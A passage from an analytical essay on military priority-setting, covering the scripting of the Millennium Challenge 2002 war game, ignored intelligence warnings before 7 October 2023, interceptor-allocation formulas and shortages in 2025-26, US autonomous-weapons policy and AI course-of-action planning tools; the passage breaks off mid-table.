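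These flaws are serious, but they don't explain the whole result. According to Van Riper's report, a retired naval officer with 30 years' experience of surface warfare found that Blue's missiles had been unable to shoot down missiles that Red launched from the air, and he reassessed the damage. When he removed every hit by an air-launched missile, Blue's losses fell by only one ship, a cruiser. His correction does not show how the fleet would have fared farther out to sea with all its defences working.

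The attack also exposed a weakness in the analytic tool, operational net assessment, which Cash admitted had "obviously" failed. He said his team, which knew both sides' plans, could see the strike coming and wondered why Blue's staff could not. He also said Blue's commander, Lieutenant General B. B. Bell, had sensed the attack while talking with other commanders, although his staff had "absolutely no idea". Cash took this as evidence of the value of experienced judgment, but the evidence is weak because Bell's suspicion did not save the ships, and Cash himself asked why nobody had acted to prevent the attack.

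### The restart and the restrictions

The controllers ruled that Red had destroyed only four ships, none of them a major warship or an amphibious ship, and put the rest back in the game. According to Van Riper, they based that figure on which ships Blue needed to continue.

From the start, the exercise's controllers had largely barred Red from launching attacks at night because there were too few staff to run the simulation around the clock. They rewrote the night rules twice in the two days after the attack, and the last version let Blue start fights but not Red. The larger change came on 29 July, when the exercise director began sending orders directly to the officer playing Van Riper's chief of staff. Among other things, Red had to switch on its air-defence radars so that Blue could find and destroy them, and plan to switch off any that survived along the route of an airborne landing.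 Van Riper gave up command of Red and stayed on as an adviser.

He lists several later interventions:

- On 29 July he said he would use sarin, a nerve agent, if Blue invaded the mainland. The exercise director refused, and on 3 August the controllers gave Blue's senior mentor control over where Red kept its chemical weapons.
- On 5 August Blue found that it could not gather enough force to take four islands, so the controllers told Red to script a surrender on two of them.
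- Blue could not locate the Red commander with its sensors. From 5 August the controllers supplied his position daily, until Blue's special forces killed him on schedule on 9 August.

Van Riper concluded that the result had been "preordained" from 31 July at the latest. He thought the event was useful as training but could not validate the ideas being tested.

### The organisers' reply

Kernan denied that anyone had decided the outcome in advance. He said Van Riper had judged the event as an exercise, in which troops practise what they already know, when it was primarily an experiment. It also had to accommodate live forces. The war in Afghanistan and the defence of American airspace left him only 36 hours with the C-17 transport aircraft and about 17 days for the whole event. In a real war, he said, he would have waited for chemical contamination to clear or landed somewhere else, but in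 the experiment he had neither the time nor another training area.

Zenko defends the decision to restore the fleet on similar grounds. About a fifth of the participants were in live-fire training on American bases, and they could not have continued realistically without the fleet. If Kernan had stopped when the fleet sank, he would have learned something important about missiles but wasted much of the training. He had to choose between two good uses of the same few weeks, and no simulation could have made that choice for him.

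This justifies the restart, but not treating what followed as a test. *Six Rules for Wargaming*, published by War on the Rocks, reproduces the Naval War College's definition of an experiment as a repeatable way of testing a hypothesis. Kernan could not repeat a three-week event with 13,500 people. Once controllers had arranged for radars to be in the right place and islands to surrender, Blue's success was also no evidence that its methods worked. Joint Forces Command later conceded that it had constrained Red until the end state was scripted, and that this had ensured a Blue victory. Yet Jones notes that the command's 752-page final report called the whole event a "major milestone" and rated the loss of the carrier group only "moderately unsuccessful".

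Van Riper's criticism may still have had some effect. In September 2002 Kernan put forward two of the four main ideas but held back effects-based operations and operational net assessment, which he thought were sound but not ready. In 2008 General James Mattis, who then headed the command, told it to stop using either one. Nobody seems to have lost a post over the scripting.

### Desert Crossing

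In late June 1999 General Anthony Zinni's staff at Central Command, which runs American operations in the Middle East, held a war game called Desert Crossing to explore what might happen if Saddam Hussein lost power in Iraq. In *Analytic Wargaming on the Rise*, Appleget and Cameron call its results an "eerie prediction" of the sectarian violence and regional power struggles that followed the American invasion of 2003, and say the game would have been a great success if American leaders had given it any credence. They teach war-gaming and have an interest in showing its value, but the danger of disorder after Saddam was on record four years before the invasion.

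The leaders in 2003 may not have considered those results at all. Zinni, who had retired in 2000, later said that he telephoned Central Command before the invasion and urged his successors to look at Desert Crossing again, but they had never heard of it. If so, the warning was lost through a change of staff. Millennium Challenge had a better chance of influencing the same war, because Defence Secretary Donald Rumsfeld asked Kernan which of its lessons applied to Iraq.

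### Israel's office for disagreement

In October 1973 Egypt and Syria surprised Israel with an attack on Yom Kippur. Israeli military intelligence had believed that Egypt would not fight until it had aircraft that could strike deep into Israel, and that Syria would not fight without Egypt. Analysts explained away the troops massing on both borders because the buildup did not fit this belief, which Israelis came to call "the conception".

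The government appointed a state commission of inquiry under Shimon Agranat, the president of the Supreme Court. In April 1974 the commission recommended removing the army's chief of staff and the head of military intelligence, but it did not hold Prime Minister Golda Meir or Defence Minister Moshe Dayan directly responsible. It also wanted more than one body to assess intelligence, so that a single mistaken belief would be less likely to prevail.

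Military intelligence created a control department that year, usually called the devil's advocate office in English. According to Al Majalla, its nickname, Ipcha Mistabra, is an Aramaic phrase meaning that the opposite turned out to be true. Its officers read the same material as the main body of analysts, pick a widely shared assessment and write the best case they can for a different conclusion. They also write papers on sudden changes for the worse that nobody else is predicting. They can send their work straight to the head of military intelligence and to political leaders, so the analysts they criticise cannot block it. The recipients do not have to act on it.

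By 2023 the office had shrunk to a handful of people, according to The Cipher Brief's *One Year Later, Lessons from Israel's October 7 Intelligence Failures*. Most senior officers and ministers had also adopted a new conception, that Hamas was deterred and preferred quiet, Qatari money and permits for Gazans to work in Israel.

### The warnings of 2023

The head of the office later listed his warnings in a letter, which Channel 12 reported and The Times of Israel summarised in *Head of IDF Devil's Advocate Unit tried repeatedly in September to warn*. He had argued that Hamas would soon start a confrontation because Israel and Saudi Arabia were moving towards normal relations and the Palestinian Authority, Hamas's rival in the West Bank, was recovering. He made this argument in two papers, on 21 and 26 September, in a speech at an annual strategy session on 26 September, and the next day at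 a weekly debate before the head of military intelligence, Major General Aharon Haliva.

He wrote eight weeks after the attack that both papers had gone to all the decision-makers in the army and the government. This is his own account, and it does not prove that any minister read them. The warning was right about Hamas's intentions and nearly right about the timing. But the passages that reached the press gave no day or method, and a "confrontation" with Hamas had usually meant rockets.

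Other warnings reached the prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu, that year. Asharq Al-Awsat's *Israeli Intelligence Predicted Hamas Attack, Netanyahu Ignored Warning* describes two documents in which military intelligence analysts forecast an attack in 2023 by Hamas, the Lebanese group Hezbollah, or both. In July Ronen Bar, the head of the Shin Bet security service, told Netanyahu that "war is coming". According to an article in War on the Rocks, Bar thought Iran and its allies saw Israel as weakened by the quarrel over Netanyahu's plan to limit the courts. Netanyahu's supporters reply that nobody gave him a warning focused on Gaza. The Jewish Virtual Library adds that some of the warnings seemed intended to stop the court plan, which gave ministers who supported it a reason to discount them.

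The most precise warnings came from lower ranks. In 2022 Israeli intelligence obtained a Hamas plan for a large assault on a Saturday or a Jewish holiday, and code-named it Jericho Wall. A non-commissioned officer in Unit 8200, the army's electronic intelligence service, saw Hamas practising much of it. According to Lawfare, she wrote three warnings in six months, and women soldiers who monitored the border cameras also reported suspicious activity. IDA, an American defence research institute, quotes her as writing that "it is no longer a plan only on paper". A lieutenant colonel replied, "It sounds imaginary to me." The Jerusalem Post reported that her superior in the Gaza Division either withheld her September warning from Haliva or passed on a vague version on 3 October.

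### Where the soldiers and the listeners were

Israel's standing army could not be strong everywhere. Iran had a nuclear programme, and Hezbollah had an estimated 150,000 rockets and missiles, many times Hamas's arsenal. In the West Bank, Palestinian attacks and settler violence were increasing, and the army had stationed far more battalions there than around Gaza. A few days before Hamas's attack on 7 October 2023, it moved two commando companies from the Gaza area to the West Bank.

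Commanders felt able to station fewer troops on the Gaza border because in 2021 Israel had finished a barrier there with an underground wall, sensors and remotely operated guns. They also cut back on intelligence. In 2022 Unit 8200 stopped listening to Hamas fighters' hand-held radios because its officers considered it a waste of effort.

This ranking made sense if Hamas was deterred. Hezbollah was the more dangerous enemy, and the West Bank was where Israelis were being killed that year. But the ranking made the belief about Hamas harder to correct, because officers who thought Gaza was quiet sent fewer people to listen there and so heard less that might have changed their minds. Limor (2023) argues in *Israel had slam dunk intelligence on the Oct. 7 attack* that the signs that did come through should have prompted a new effort to collect intelligence.

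### The army's investigations and the missing commission

The army published the main results of its own investigations in February 2025 and admitted that it had failed to protect Israeli civilians. Its investigators found that commanders had treated Gaza as a secondary front behind Iran and Hezbollah and had prepared for small raids, not for an assault by thousands of people at dozens of places. The night before the attack, officers noticed that Hamas members had activated Israeli SIM cards. The chief of staff, Lieutenant General Herzi Halevi, and others discussed this and other signs, but they thought an exercise more likely than an attack and put off larger measures until morning.

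*Early Warning Revisited*, an Israeli army study, blames the intelligence services for giving no warning of the attack, and blames both them and the senior command for not noticing that their ideas about Hamas were out of date.

Most of the senior officers concerned eventually left.

| Person | Post on 7 October 2023 | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Aharon Haliva | Head of military intelligence | Resigned in April 2024 |
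| Avi Rosenfeld | Commander of the Gaza Division | Resigned in June 2024 |
| Yossi Sariel | Commander of Unit 8200 | Resigned in September 2024 |
| Yoav Gallant | Defence minister | Dismissed by Netanyahu in November 2024 |
| Herzi Halevi | Chief of staff | Announced his resignation in January 2025 and left in March |
| Yaron Finkelman | Head of Southern Command | Announced his resignation in January 2025 |
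| Ronen Bar | Head of the Shin Bet | Dismissed by the government in March 2025; the Supreme Court suspended the dismissal and later ruled it unlawful; he left in June |

Punishment for 7 October does not fully explain the two dismissals. Gallant had quarrelled with Netanyahu over military service for ultra-Orthodox men, a hostage deal and Gallant's demand for a state inquiry. The Supreme Court found that Netanyahu had a conflict of interest in removing Bar, whose agency was investigating the prime minister's aides.

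Halevi's successor, Lieutenant General Eyal Zamir, asked a panel led by Sami Turgeman, a retired general, to review the army's investigations. The panel judged several of them inadequate. In November 2025 Zamir discharged several officers from the reserves, including Haliva and Finkelman. They had already given up their commands, so the penalty was mainly symbolic.

Army investigators could not judge ministers, and military and political leaders disagree about who knew what. Halevi said as he left office that Netanyahu's intelligence officer had known of Hamas's preparations just before the attack and had not told him. The National's *Intelligence experts discuss bitter aftermath of Israel's October 7 inquiry* (2025) reported that Netanyahu's office defended the officer as "moral and trustworthy".

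A state commission like Agranat's could question both men under oath. Under Israeli law, the government decides whether to create one, but the president of the Supreme Court picks its members. Netanyahu first said an inquiry should wait until the war ended. His ministers then argued that much of the public would not trust a panel chosen by the court's president, Isaac Amit, whom the justice minister refused to recognise. Bereaved families and the opposition answered that politicians should not choose their own investigators. Polls have repeatedly shown that most Israelis want a state commission.

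In November 2025 Israel's cabinet voted for a different kind of inquiry, in which ministers would decide what to examine. In December parliament gave preliminary approval to a bill that would have politicians choose the members. After Pearl Harbor, by comparison, a presidential commission reported within seven weeks, and Congress finished an inquiry in July 1946, less than a year after the war ended.

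### Ignored warnings and competing ones

Leaders heard the red team's objections in both cases, so these failures are not explained very well by the idea that leaders ignore red teams. The organisers of Millennium Challenge overruled Van Riper because they had other uses for the time. The head of the devil's advocate office had two papers in wide circulation and a hearing before the head of military intelligence, which was better access than most critics could hope for. The idea fits the non-commissioned officer in Unit 8200 best, because a superior dismissed what she had seen, although she did not belong to a red team.

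The other explanation is that leaders receive many warnings and have to choose which to act on. Within a few months, Netanyahu and his generals were warned about Hezbollah, Iran, the West Bank and Gaza. Moving troops in response to every warning would have exhausted the army and left another border weaker. A paper predicting that Hamas would soon want a confrontation still left them to decide how many battalions to take from the West Bank.

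Because a devil's advocate's job is to disagree, a commander also has good reason to discount its warnings unless they come with new evidence. Suppose the commander thinks there is a 1 per cent chance of an attack next month. A devil's advocate office warns of one in 90 per cent of the months before a real attack, but also in 60 per cent of quiet months. By Bayes's rule, its warning should raise the commander's estimate only to about 1.5 per cent. A warning from an analyst who warns before only half of real attacks, but in just 2 per cent of quiet months, should raise it to about 20 per cent. These numbers are invented, and the Israeli office may have warned of war less often than the office in this example.

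The need to choose between threats explains why commanders did not reinforce Gaza after the September papers, but it explains less well why they did not take other steps. Listening to the radios again, or asking more analysts to compare Jericho Wall with what Hamas was practising, would have diverted few resources from the northern border. Kimmel's critics made a similar point about the radar sets on Oahu. It is also doubtful that the leaders weighed a Hamas invasion against the other dangers, since most of them did not believe Hamas would attempt one.

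Stein (2024) attributes the surprise partly to leaders' worldviews and the political priorities that follow from them. The government had built its Gaza policy on the belief that it could contain Hamas. Accepting the devil's advocate's argument would have meant reconsidering both that policy and the deployment of troops, and a small office in military intelligence had no power to make ministers do either.

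## Air defence: deciding which sites the interceptors protect

Israel's leaders had weeks to consider the warnings of September 2023, but an air-defence crew has a few minutes at most after a ballistic missile is launched. In a large raid, the crew may face dozens of missiles and drones at once. Software can track them all, predict where each will land and assign interceptors (missiles that destroy other missiles or aircraft) within seconds. This is the hardest case for Denzel's claim, because nobody has time to weigh one site against another during a raid. It also became urgent in 2025 and 2026, when wars with Iran used up American interceptors much faster than factories could replace them.

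### From critical assets to defended assets

American doctrine assumes that there will be more sites to protect than interceptors to protect them. Under the Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Countering Air and Missile Threats* (2017), commanders therefore settle most of the priorities in advance:

1. The joint force commander, who leads forces from several services, has the planning staff draw up a critical asset list. It ranks air bases, ports, headquarters, towns and military units, and each phase of an operation has its own list.
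2. The area air defence commander, who runs the radars, launchers and defending fighters, allocates them to assets on that list. Those that receive active protection make up the shorter defended asset list.
3. The joint force commander approves the defended asset list.

Staff usually rank the assets by three criteria. Criticality is how badly the mission would suffer if the enemy damaged or destroyed an asset. Vulnerability covers how exposed it is and how long it would take to repair or replace. Threat is the probability that the enemy will attack it. A port's only fuel pier might score highly on criticality and vulnerability even if the enemy had shown no interest in it.

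The manual calls this process "objective", but staff weigh the criteria according to the commander's intent and plan. Defining criticality as importance to the mission is also a value judgment, and it means that a town ranks highly only if protecting its people is part of the mission or if losing it would cause other military harm. The manual's sample lists rank population centres third in two phases of a campaign and fifth in another. Commanders can also list places whose loss might break up a coalition or give the enemy a propaganda victory, which staff could not identify by counting aircraft or tons of fuel.

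Each asset then gets a level of protection, the probability that it will survive an attack without damage that cripples the mission. If the interceptors cannot provide that level, the area air defence commander should recommend attacking the enemy's launchers instead. A board reviews the list as the campaign goes on, and "inventory depletion" is a recognised reason for changing it. Changes go back to the joint force commander for approval.

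The joint force commander normally delegates the authority to fire to the area air defence commander, who may pass it on to regional or sector commanders as long as they follow the defended asset list. An officer far below the joint force commander can therefore decide when to fire, but not which sites to protect first.

### How software assigns the interceptors

Matching interceptors to incoming missiles is a version of the weapon-target assignment problem, a classic of operational research. Norkin (2026), in *Probabilistic Weapon-Target Allocation Models for the Critical Infrastructure Protection*, sets out several forms of it. The one that fits a single raid is to minimise

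Σ_j V_j × Π_i (1 − p_ij)^(x_ij)

Here V_j is the value of the site that missile *j* threatens, and p_ij is the chance that interceptor *i* destroys missile *j*. The software sets x_ij to 1 if it fires interceptor *i* at missile *j* and to 0 otherwise. Each interceptor can go to only one missile. Π multiplies the chances of a miss together, which gives the probability that the missile gets through. Multiplying this by V_j gives the expected loss at that site, and Σ adds up the losses at all the sites.

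Suppose a battery has three interceptors, each with a 0.7 chance of success, and two missiles are heading for an air base worth 10 and a town worth 6.

| Interceptors for the base | Interceptors for the town | Expected loss at the base | Expected loss at the town | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0 | 0.27 | 6.00 | 6.27 |
| 2 | 1 | 0.90 | 1.80 | **2.70** |
| 1 | 2 | 3.00 | 0.54 | 3.54 |
| 0 | 3 | 10.00 | 0.16 | 10.16 |

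The best choice is two interceptors for the base and one for the town. The software calculates this, but the 10 and the 6 have to be supplied to it, like the weights in the battery case.

The exact numbers matter less than one might expect. If the town is worth 6, the software will fire in the same way whether the base is worth 7 or 60. It abandons the town only if the base is worth more than about 11.1 times as much. But that threshold depends on the number of interceptors:

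| Interceptors left | The town gets none if the base is worth more than |
|---|---|
| 4 | 37 times as much |
| 3 | 11.1 times as much |
| 2 | 3.3 times as much |
| 1 | the town |

When there are plenty of interceptors, the software needs little more from the commander than an instruction to put the base first. As they run out, it also needs a measure of how much more important the base is than the other sites, which a ranked list does not show. Someone has to turn the ranks into numbers, and that person may be a programmer. Armed forces keep their firing software secret, so it is hard to know how closely real systems follow the textbook formula or who sets the values in them.

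The formula above also ignores later raids, since it always uses every interceptor. Norkin gives another version that includes a penalty for each one fired. In the example, the first interceptor for the base reduces the expected loss by 7, the first for the town by 4.2 and the second for the base by 2.1. If the commander expects an interceptor to prevent a loss of more than 2.1 in a later raid, the battery should keep the third. If that figure is above 4.2, it should also not fire at the missile heading for the town. The purchase price is a poor guide to the penalty, because a battery may be unable to get another interceptor at any price during a war.

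Norkin also considers maximising the probability of stopping every missile, which avoids assigning values to the sites. In the example, that probability is 0.91 × 0.7, or about 64 per cent, whether the base or the town gets the second interceptor, because leaving out the values treats the two sites as equal. This might suit a nuclear attack, where a single hit would be a catastrophe, but it would make little sense for defending a base and an empty warehouse.

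Norkin's remaining option is to require a minimum level of protection for particular sites, as the defended asset list does. A commander who wanted at least 90 per cent protection for both the base and the town would need two interceptors for each. With only three interceptors in total, the software could only report that no solution exists, and the commander would have to decide which site to protect less well.

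Large raids make the calculation much harder. *Distributed Marginal Return* (2026), which proposes a faster method, notes that the problem is NP-complete, so no known method is guaranteed to find the best allocation quickly in every large case. Practical systems therefore often use a good allocation rather than the best one. Newer methods do not settle what the values should be. *Generalized Intelligence for Tactical Decision-Making* (2025) has a language model assign interceptors to targets, but it still scores each pairing partly by "mission parameters", and it can ignore decoys only if something has marked them as low priority.

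If the joint force commander has approved a current list with this sort of raid in mind, a person has set the priorities and the software is carrying them out. Denzel's claim is weaker when two towns rank equally on the list and only one interceptor is left. Some detail of the software, perhaps the order in which it read the radar tracks, could then determine which town the battery defends. The hamlets in Vietnam that just missed a better security score were in a similar position.

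### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

The US Army's Patriot system defends against aircraft and shorter-range missiles. During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, Patriot batteries shot down two friendly aircraft. On 23 March one destroyed a British Tornado on its way back to Kuwait and killed both airmen. On 2 April another hit a US Navy F/A-18 and killed the pilot.

In CNAS's *Setting the Rules for AI Warfare* (2026), Paul Scharre points out that humans were "in the loop" both times, and argues that automation contributed to the crews' failure to understand what the system was doing. After the second incident, he writes, the military effectively took the Patriot offline for the rest of the invasion. Troops lost its protection because people no longer trusted it.

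The Royal Air Force's board of inquiry into the Tornado found that the Patriot had classified the aircraft as an anti-radiation missile, a type that homes in on radar. The criteria for that class were very broad because they covered missiles from around the world, not just those Iraq was likely to have. The aircraft's identification signal was probably not working. The battery was operating on its own, without the links that would have given it a wider picture of the airspace, and the crew had about a minute to decide whether to defend themselves.

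The Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, reported in 2005 that the Patriot system worked largely automatically and that the Army had trained crews to trust the software. This made sense for a heavy missile attack, but in the Iraq war the batteries dealt with only nine ballistic missile attacks, while coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties. Even if the software mistook a friendly aircraft for a missile only once in 10,000 sorties, it would have raised about four false alarms alongside the nine real attacks.

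Both reviews focused more on criteria, training and equipment than on the soldiers at the consoles, and nobody seems to have been court-martialled. That was probably fair to the crews. But whoever drew up the broad criteria also decided how much danger to friendly airmen to accept in order to stop a missile, long before anyone knew how many friendly aircraft would fly over Iraq.

Under the 2017 Joint Chiefs of Staff manual, a commander facing a mass attack may decide to accept less certain identification, and so more friendly fire, to reduce the risk of a missile getting through. The manual also lists the Patriot among the systems that can identify targets automatically, and warns that automatic identification can lead crews to shoot down friendly or civilian aircraft.

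### What Directive 3000.09 requires

The US Department of Defense sets out its policy on autonomous weapons in Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023). The directive defines an autonomous weapon system as one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further action by an operator. Most new systems of this kind need approval from two under secretaries of defence and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff before development begins, and from a similar panel before troops receive them.

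Developers do not need this senior approval for an air defence system if an operator supervises it and it engages "materiel targets" to stop a time-critical attack or a saturation attack, which involves too many missiles or drones for people to handle one by one. The system must defend an installation with people in it, or a vehicle, ship or aircraft with people on board. A separate exemption covers the defence of uncrewed vehicles and vessels.

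The exemption covers only the senior review. Designers must still allow commanders and operators "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", and the people who authorise or operate the system must still follow the law of war and the rules of engagement. The directive does not specify how much judgment is appropriate. In a saturation attack, human judgment may be limited to switching the system on, watching it and stopping it if something goes wrong.

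The 2012 version of the Department of Defense directive allowed "human-supervised" systems to defend crewed installations and platforms but not to select people as targets. The 2023 version uses "operator-supervised" instead. Human Rights Watch (2023) noted that the department also removed "human" before "operator" in the definition of an autonomous weapon, but this makes little practical difference because the directive defines an operator as a person. The limit to materiel targets may also make little difference in cases like those of 2003, because a Tornado jet counts as materiel even with its two crew members aboard.

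More importantly, the exemption now covers networked defence, in which the weapon can be some distance from the site it protects. The US Army is introducing such a network. Brigadier General William Parker, who commands the Army's air defences in the Pacific, says in Military Times' *Role of Indo-Pacific air defenders has evolved dramatically, US Army commander says* (2026) that it can combine data from any sensor and pass a target to the most effective launcher. This should waste fewer interceptors, but it also lets one calculation weigh many more sites against each other.

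The 2023 directive was apparently still in force in late 2026, though officials and experts disagreed about its terms. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, argued for updating the directive's definitions and wrote that nobody could agree on what "autonomous weapons" means. Other Pentagon policies had moved towards greater speed. According to NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, targeting doctrine revised in April 2026 describes future systems in which AI starts an action and a human monitors it. Supervised air defence already works that way. The Pentagon responded that a human is always in the loop for critical decisions.

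In September Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth signed a memo to get counter-drone systems to troops faster. ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment* reports that the memo leaves the rules on using them unchanged. An official who rejects a request must now give a signed explanation, and commanders should count delay as a risk. This creates some accountability, but it puts most of the pressure on officials who reject requests.

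KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) describes how the Government Accountability Office, Congress's watchdog, surveyed officials working on ten of the Pentagon's more than 300 AI projects. Three did not know whether anyone would monitor their system continuously once troops were using it. The responsible-AI office, which was meant to teach developers about responsible use, had also filled only three of its ten posts.

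### How many interceptors were left

In June 2025 Israel and the United States fought Iran for twelve days. They are thought to have used about a quarter of all American THAAD interceptors, which destroy ballistic missiles at higher altitudes than the Patriot does. Israel also ran short of interceptors. The Wall Street Journal, as quoted in Semafor's *Gulf officials insist weapons systems are well stocked amid questions* (2026), reported that Israel let missiles hit some civilian areas to save interceptors for strategic sites. In terms of the example, that would mean valuing an interceptor at more than 4.2.

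A larger war began on 28 February 2026, when the United States and Israel attacked Iran. *US military has used up nearly 80% of key missile interceptors* (Cohen, Sciutto and Britzky, 2026) cites an estimate by the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington research institute, of the American interceptor stock before the war, and figures from unnamed officials on how much of that stock has been used.

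| | THAAD | Patriot |
|---|---|---|
| US stock before the war | 452 | About 2,200 of the two newest types |
| Share used by early August 2026 | Nearly 80% | Roughly half |

Later that month, AP's *Iran war has burned through 65% of US Patriot missiles, analysis says* put the number of Patriots used at about 1,500. The real stocks are secret and estimates differ, but all describe a severe shortage. On these figures, the United States had about 90 THAAD interceptors left, enough for about 45 incoming missiles if crews fire two at each.

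Replacing them will take years. In March, Secretary of State Marco Rubio said that Iran could build 100 missiles a month and the United States only "six or seven interceptors". He must have been talking about THAAD, since Lockheed Martin was already making several hundred Patriot missiles a year. At six or seven a month, replacing the THAAD interceptors used by August would take between four and five years.

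Drones made the shortage worse. Suorsa's *The Role of Airborne Early Warning & Control Platforms* reports that Iran launched about 4,400 Shahed attack drones from the start of the war to early April, half of them at the United Arab Emirates. The Gulf states seemed to be shooting at many of them with Patriots. A Patriot missile costs about $4 million and a drone as little as $20,000, according to an article in The Conversation. Ukraine, which has had years of practice, saves its Patriots for ballistic missiles and uses cheaper weapons, including machine guns, against drones. Choosing weapons by type of threat also sets priorities, without requiring a decision about whose town matters more.

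Iran also attacked the air defences. Its missiles and drones damaged or destroyed several early-warning and THAAD radars, and on 27 March they destroyed an American AWACS radar aircraft at Prince Sultan Air Base in Saudi Arabia. The assignment formula multiplies the interceptors' chances of missing, which assumes that each one succeeds or fails independently. That assumption is poor when they all depend on one radar. American doctrine lists both AWACS aircraft and air-defence radars as assets that may need protection, so the planners had probably not overlooked them, though they may have lacked the means to protect them.

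### Who decided which countries to cover

A joint force commander can rank the sites within one region. The secretary of defence, acting for the president, decides how to divide forces between regions. Neither Hegseth nor President Donald Trump seems to have explained in public how they ranked Israel, the Gulf states, Europe and the Pacific, so outsiders have to infer their priorities from what happened.

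In the first week of the war, a senior Gulf official complained in The Irish Times' *How shrinking weapons stockpiles could affect the Iran conflict* (2026) that his country had asked for more interceptors and its friends were "not yet giving". Officials from two other Gulf states said they were also looking for more. Israel had received its first airlift of American munitions on the third day, and an American carrier group was helping to defend it. Many people in the Gulf concluded that Washington had put Israel first. They may have been right, but the evidence is thin. The airlift may not have contained any interceptors, the Emirates and Qatar denied that they were running out, and one person involved said resupply was slow because everyone needed it at once.

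In August an American defence official and a NATO official called Europe's shortage of advanced interceptors "beyond critical" and blamed it mainly on the war with Iran, according to Arab News' *US Patriot missile stocks in Europe are ‘beyond critical’* (2026). Whoever sent or fired the missing interceptors had accepted a greater risk from Russia, but nobody had to announce this as a decision about Europe.

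By then the shortage was affecting the war's aims. On Friday 31 July Trump gave Hegseth the final order for massive strikes on Iran, then told him to stand down that weekend. According to Cohen and colleagues, Gulf allies had told Trump they feared retaliation against their energy plants, and his military advisers had warned again about munitions. The two reasons are hard to separate, since the allies would have had less to fear if the magazines had been full. The president himself decided that the best way to protect the sites was to avoid provoking an attack on them.

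Some of the priorities were set long before the war. The US Air Force relies on the Army to defend its bases from missiles, much as Admiral Bloch relied on Kimmel for patrol aircraft. RealClearDefense's *Closing the Missile (Defense) Gap* (2026) argues that the Army spent years funding programmes it considered more important, and that Iran then damaged more than a dozen Air Force aircraft on the ground. The article supports a $1.4 billion Air Force budget request, which is a reason to treat its criticism of the Army with caution. Even so, nobody drawing up a list of sites to defend in February 2026 could have assigned those bases batteries that the Army had never bought.

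Officials mostly denied there was a shortage. The Pentagon's spokesman said the military had everything it needed, and the White House said it had more than enough munitions. In mid-September, *Why the US needs to rebuild its missile interceptor arsenal* (Watkins, 2026) still reported that the Pentagon faced critical shortages unless it moved quickly.

Militaries have good reason to keep the defended asset list itself secret, because an enemy who saw it would know where to aim. Secrecy also prevents people who live beside an undefended site from finding out that it is undefended, or objecting. The formulas that hospitals use to allocate donated organs also determine who goes without, but patients can read the weights in those formulas.

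## AI tools that draft and rank military plans, 2025 and 2026

Air-defence software applies values that somebody chose before the raid. In 2025 and 2026 American forces tested AI tools at an earlier stage of command, when a staff is still working out what its force could do. These tools draft courses of action, then score and rank them. In the US Air Force's best-known trial, 97 per cent of the best tool's plans were judged workable, and the software took less than a minute. Human planners took about 19 minutes, and only 48 per cent of their plans were judged workable. But the planners and the tools were given the commander's aims in advance, so the trial did not test whether software could choose between aims.

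### How a planning tool works

Armed forces publish little about their planning software. One of the fuller public descriptions comes from South Korea, where Park, Shim and Kim (2026), in *Architecture of an AI-Based Automated Course of Action Generation System*, proposed a design that works roughly like this:

1. A language model reads the order from the higher headquarters. It extracts the unit's tasks, their purpose and any limits, and infers further tasks that the order only implies.
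2. Other models combine maps, weather data and reports of enemy positions. They use the enemy's doctrine to estimate where unseen units are, list what the enemy could do and pick the most likely course.
3. The software generates friendly courses of action from the available routes and forces.
4. It plays each of them against the enemy's most likely course in a simulation.
5. It scores the results on chance of success, expected losses and reliability, and recommends the best.

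A priority can enter at every step, and the commander who receives the list may have supplied few of them.

| Step | The priority that enters | Who probably sets it |
|---|---|---|
| Reading the order | Which tasks come first, including those the order only implies | The higher commander, as the language model interprets the order |
| Predicting the enemy | Whether to plan against the likeliest enemy action or the most dangerous | The designer |
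| Generating options | What rules an option out, and when to stop looking | The designer |
| Simulating | Which effects to count, such as harm to civilians | The designer |
| Scoring | The criteria and their weights | The commander, the staff or a programmer |
| Listing | How many options the commander sees | The designer or the staff |

Users of a planning tool can easily overlook the choice of which enemy moves it simulates. A tool that simulates only the most likely move leaves out more dangerous ones, which Kimmel and Short also neglected in 1941.

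The scoring step needs an objective function. Scale AI, a company that builds planning software for the Pentagon, describes systems that would optimise plans "to maximize the probability of victory". Taken literally, that objective would rank a plan with an 80 per cent chance of victory and 5,000 dead above one with a 79 per cent chance and 500 dead. The company presumably expects users to add other criteria, which would need to be weighted.

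### One prototype's weights

Corbett (2026), in *AGAMOTTO*, published the weights of a prototype from the US Army Cyber Institute. It is meant to help the leaders of small units plan an attack within a few hours. The prototype uses reinforcement learning, in which software tries out actions in a simulation and learns to repeat the ones that earn points. In the test, a squad of about ten soldiers had to destroy an enemy squad of the same size in a simulated village. These were the main rewards:

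| Event | Points |
|---|---|
| Enemy squad destroyed | +5 |
| Friendly squad destroyed | −5 |
| One enemy soldier killed | +0.45 |
| One friendly soldier killed | −0.50 |
| A decision that brings the squad closer to the enemy | +0.002 |
| A decision that takes it farther away | −0.0008 |

Leaving movement aside, a plan that kills all ten enemy soldiers and loses nine of the squad scores 5 + 4.5 − 4.5 = 5. A plan that kills nine, loses nobody and lets one man escape scores 4.05. The software would therefore rank the first plan higher, and few squad leaders would agree. This shows how much a leader could miss by seeing the recommended route without the table. It is only a minor criticism of the prototype, because Corbett presents the weights as an initial attempt for a single type of mission.

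The software did not find a good plan. Training took less than four of the six hours Corbett allowed, on a computer costing about $5,000. In the standard version, the trained squad averaged 7.75 points without killing or losing anyone. Corbett thinks the training settled too early on a mediocre route. The rewards may also have been at fault, because a perfect victory earns 9.5 points and ends the run, while 5,000 small steps towards the enemy could earn up to 10.

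### The Air Force trials at Nellis

In 2025 the US Air Force ran three trials called Decision Advantage Sprints for Human-Machine Teaming, or DASH. Breaking Defense's *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can* (2025) covers the first two. The U.S. Air Force's *Air Force experiments with AI, boosts battle management speed and accuracy* gives the official results of the second. *Human-machine teaming in battle management*, which Henley wrote for the Air Force, describes the third, where the well-known figures come from.

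| Trial | Speed | Quality of the plans |
|---|---|---|
| DASH 1 | Tools about seven times faster | Tools made no more mistakes than people |
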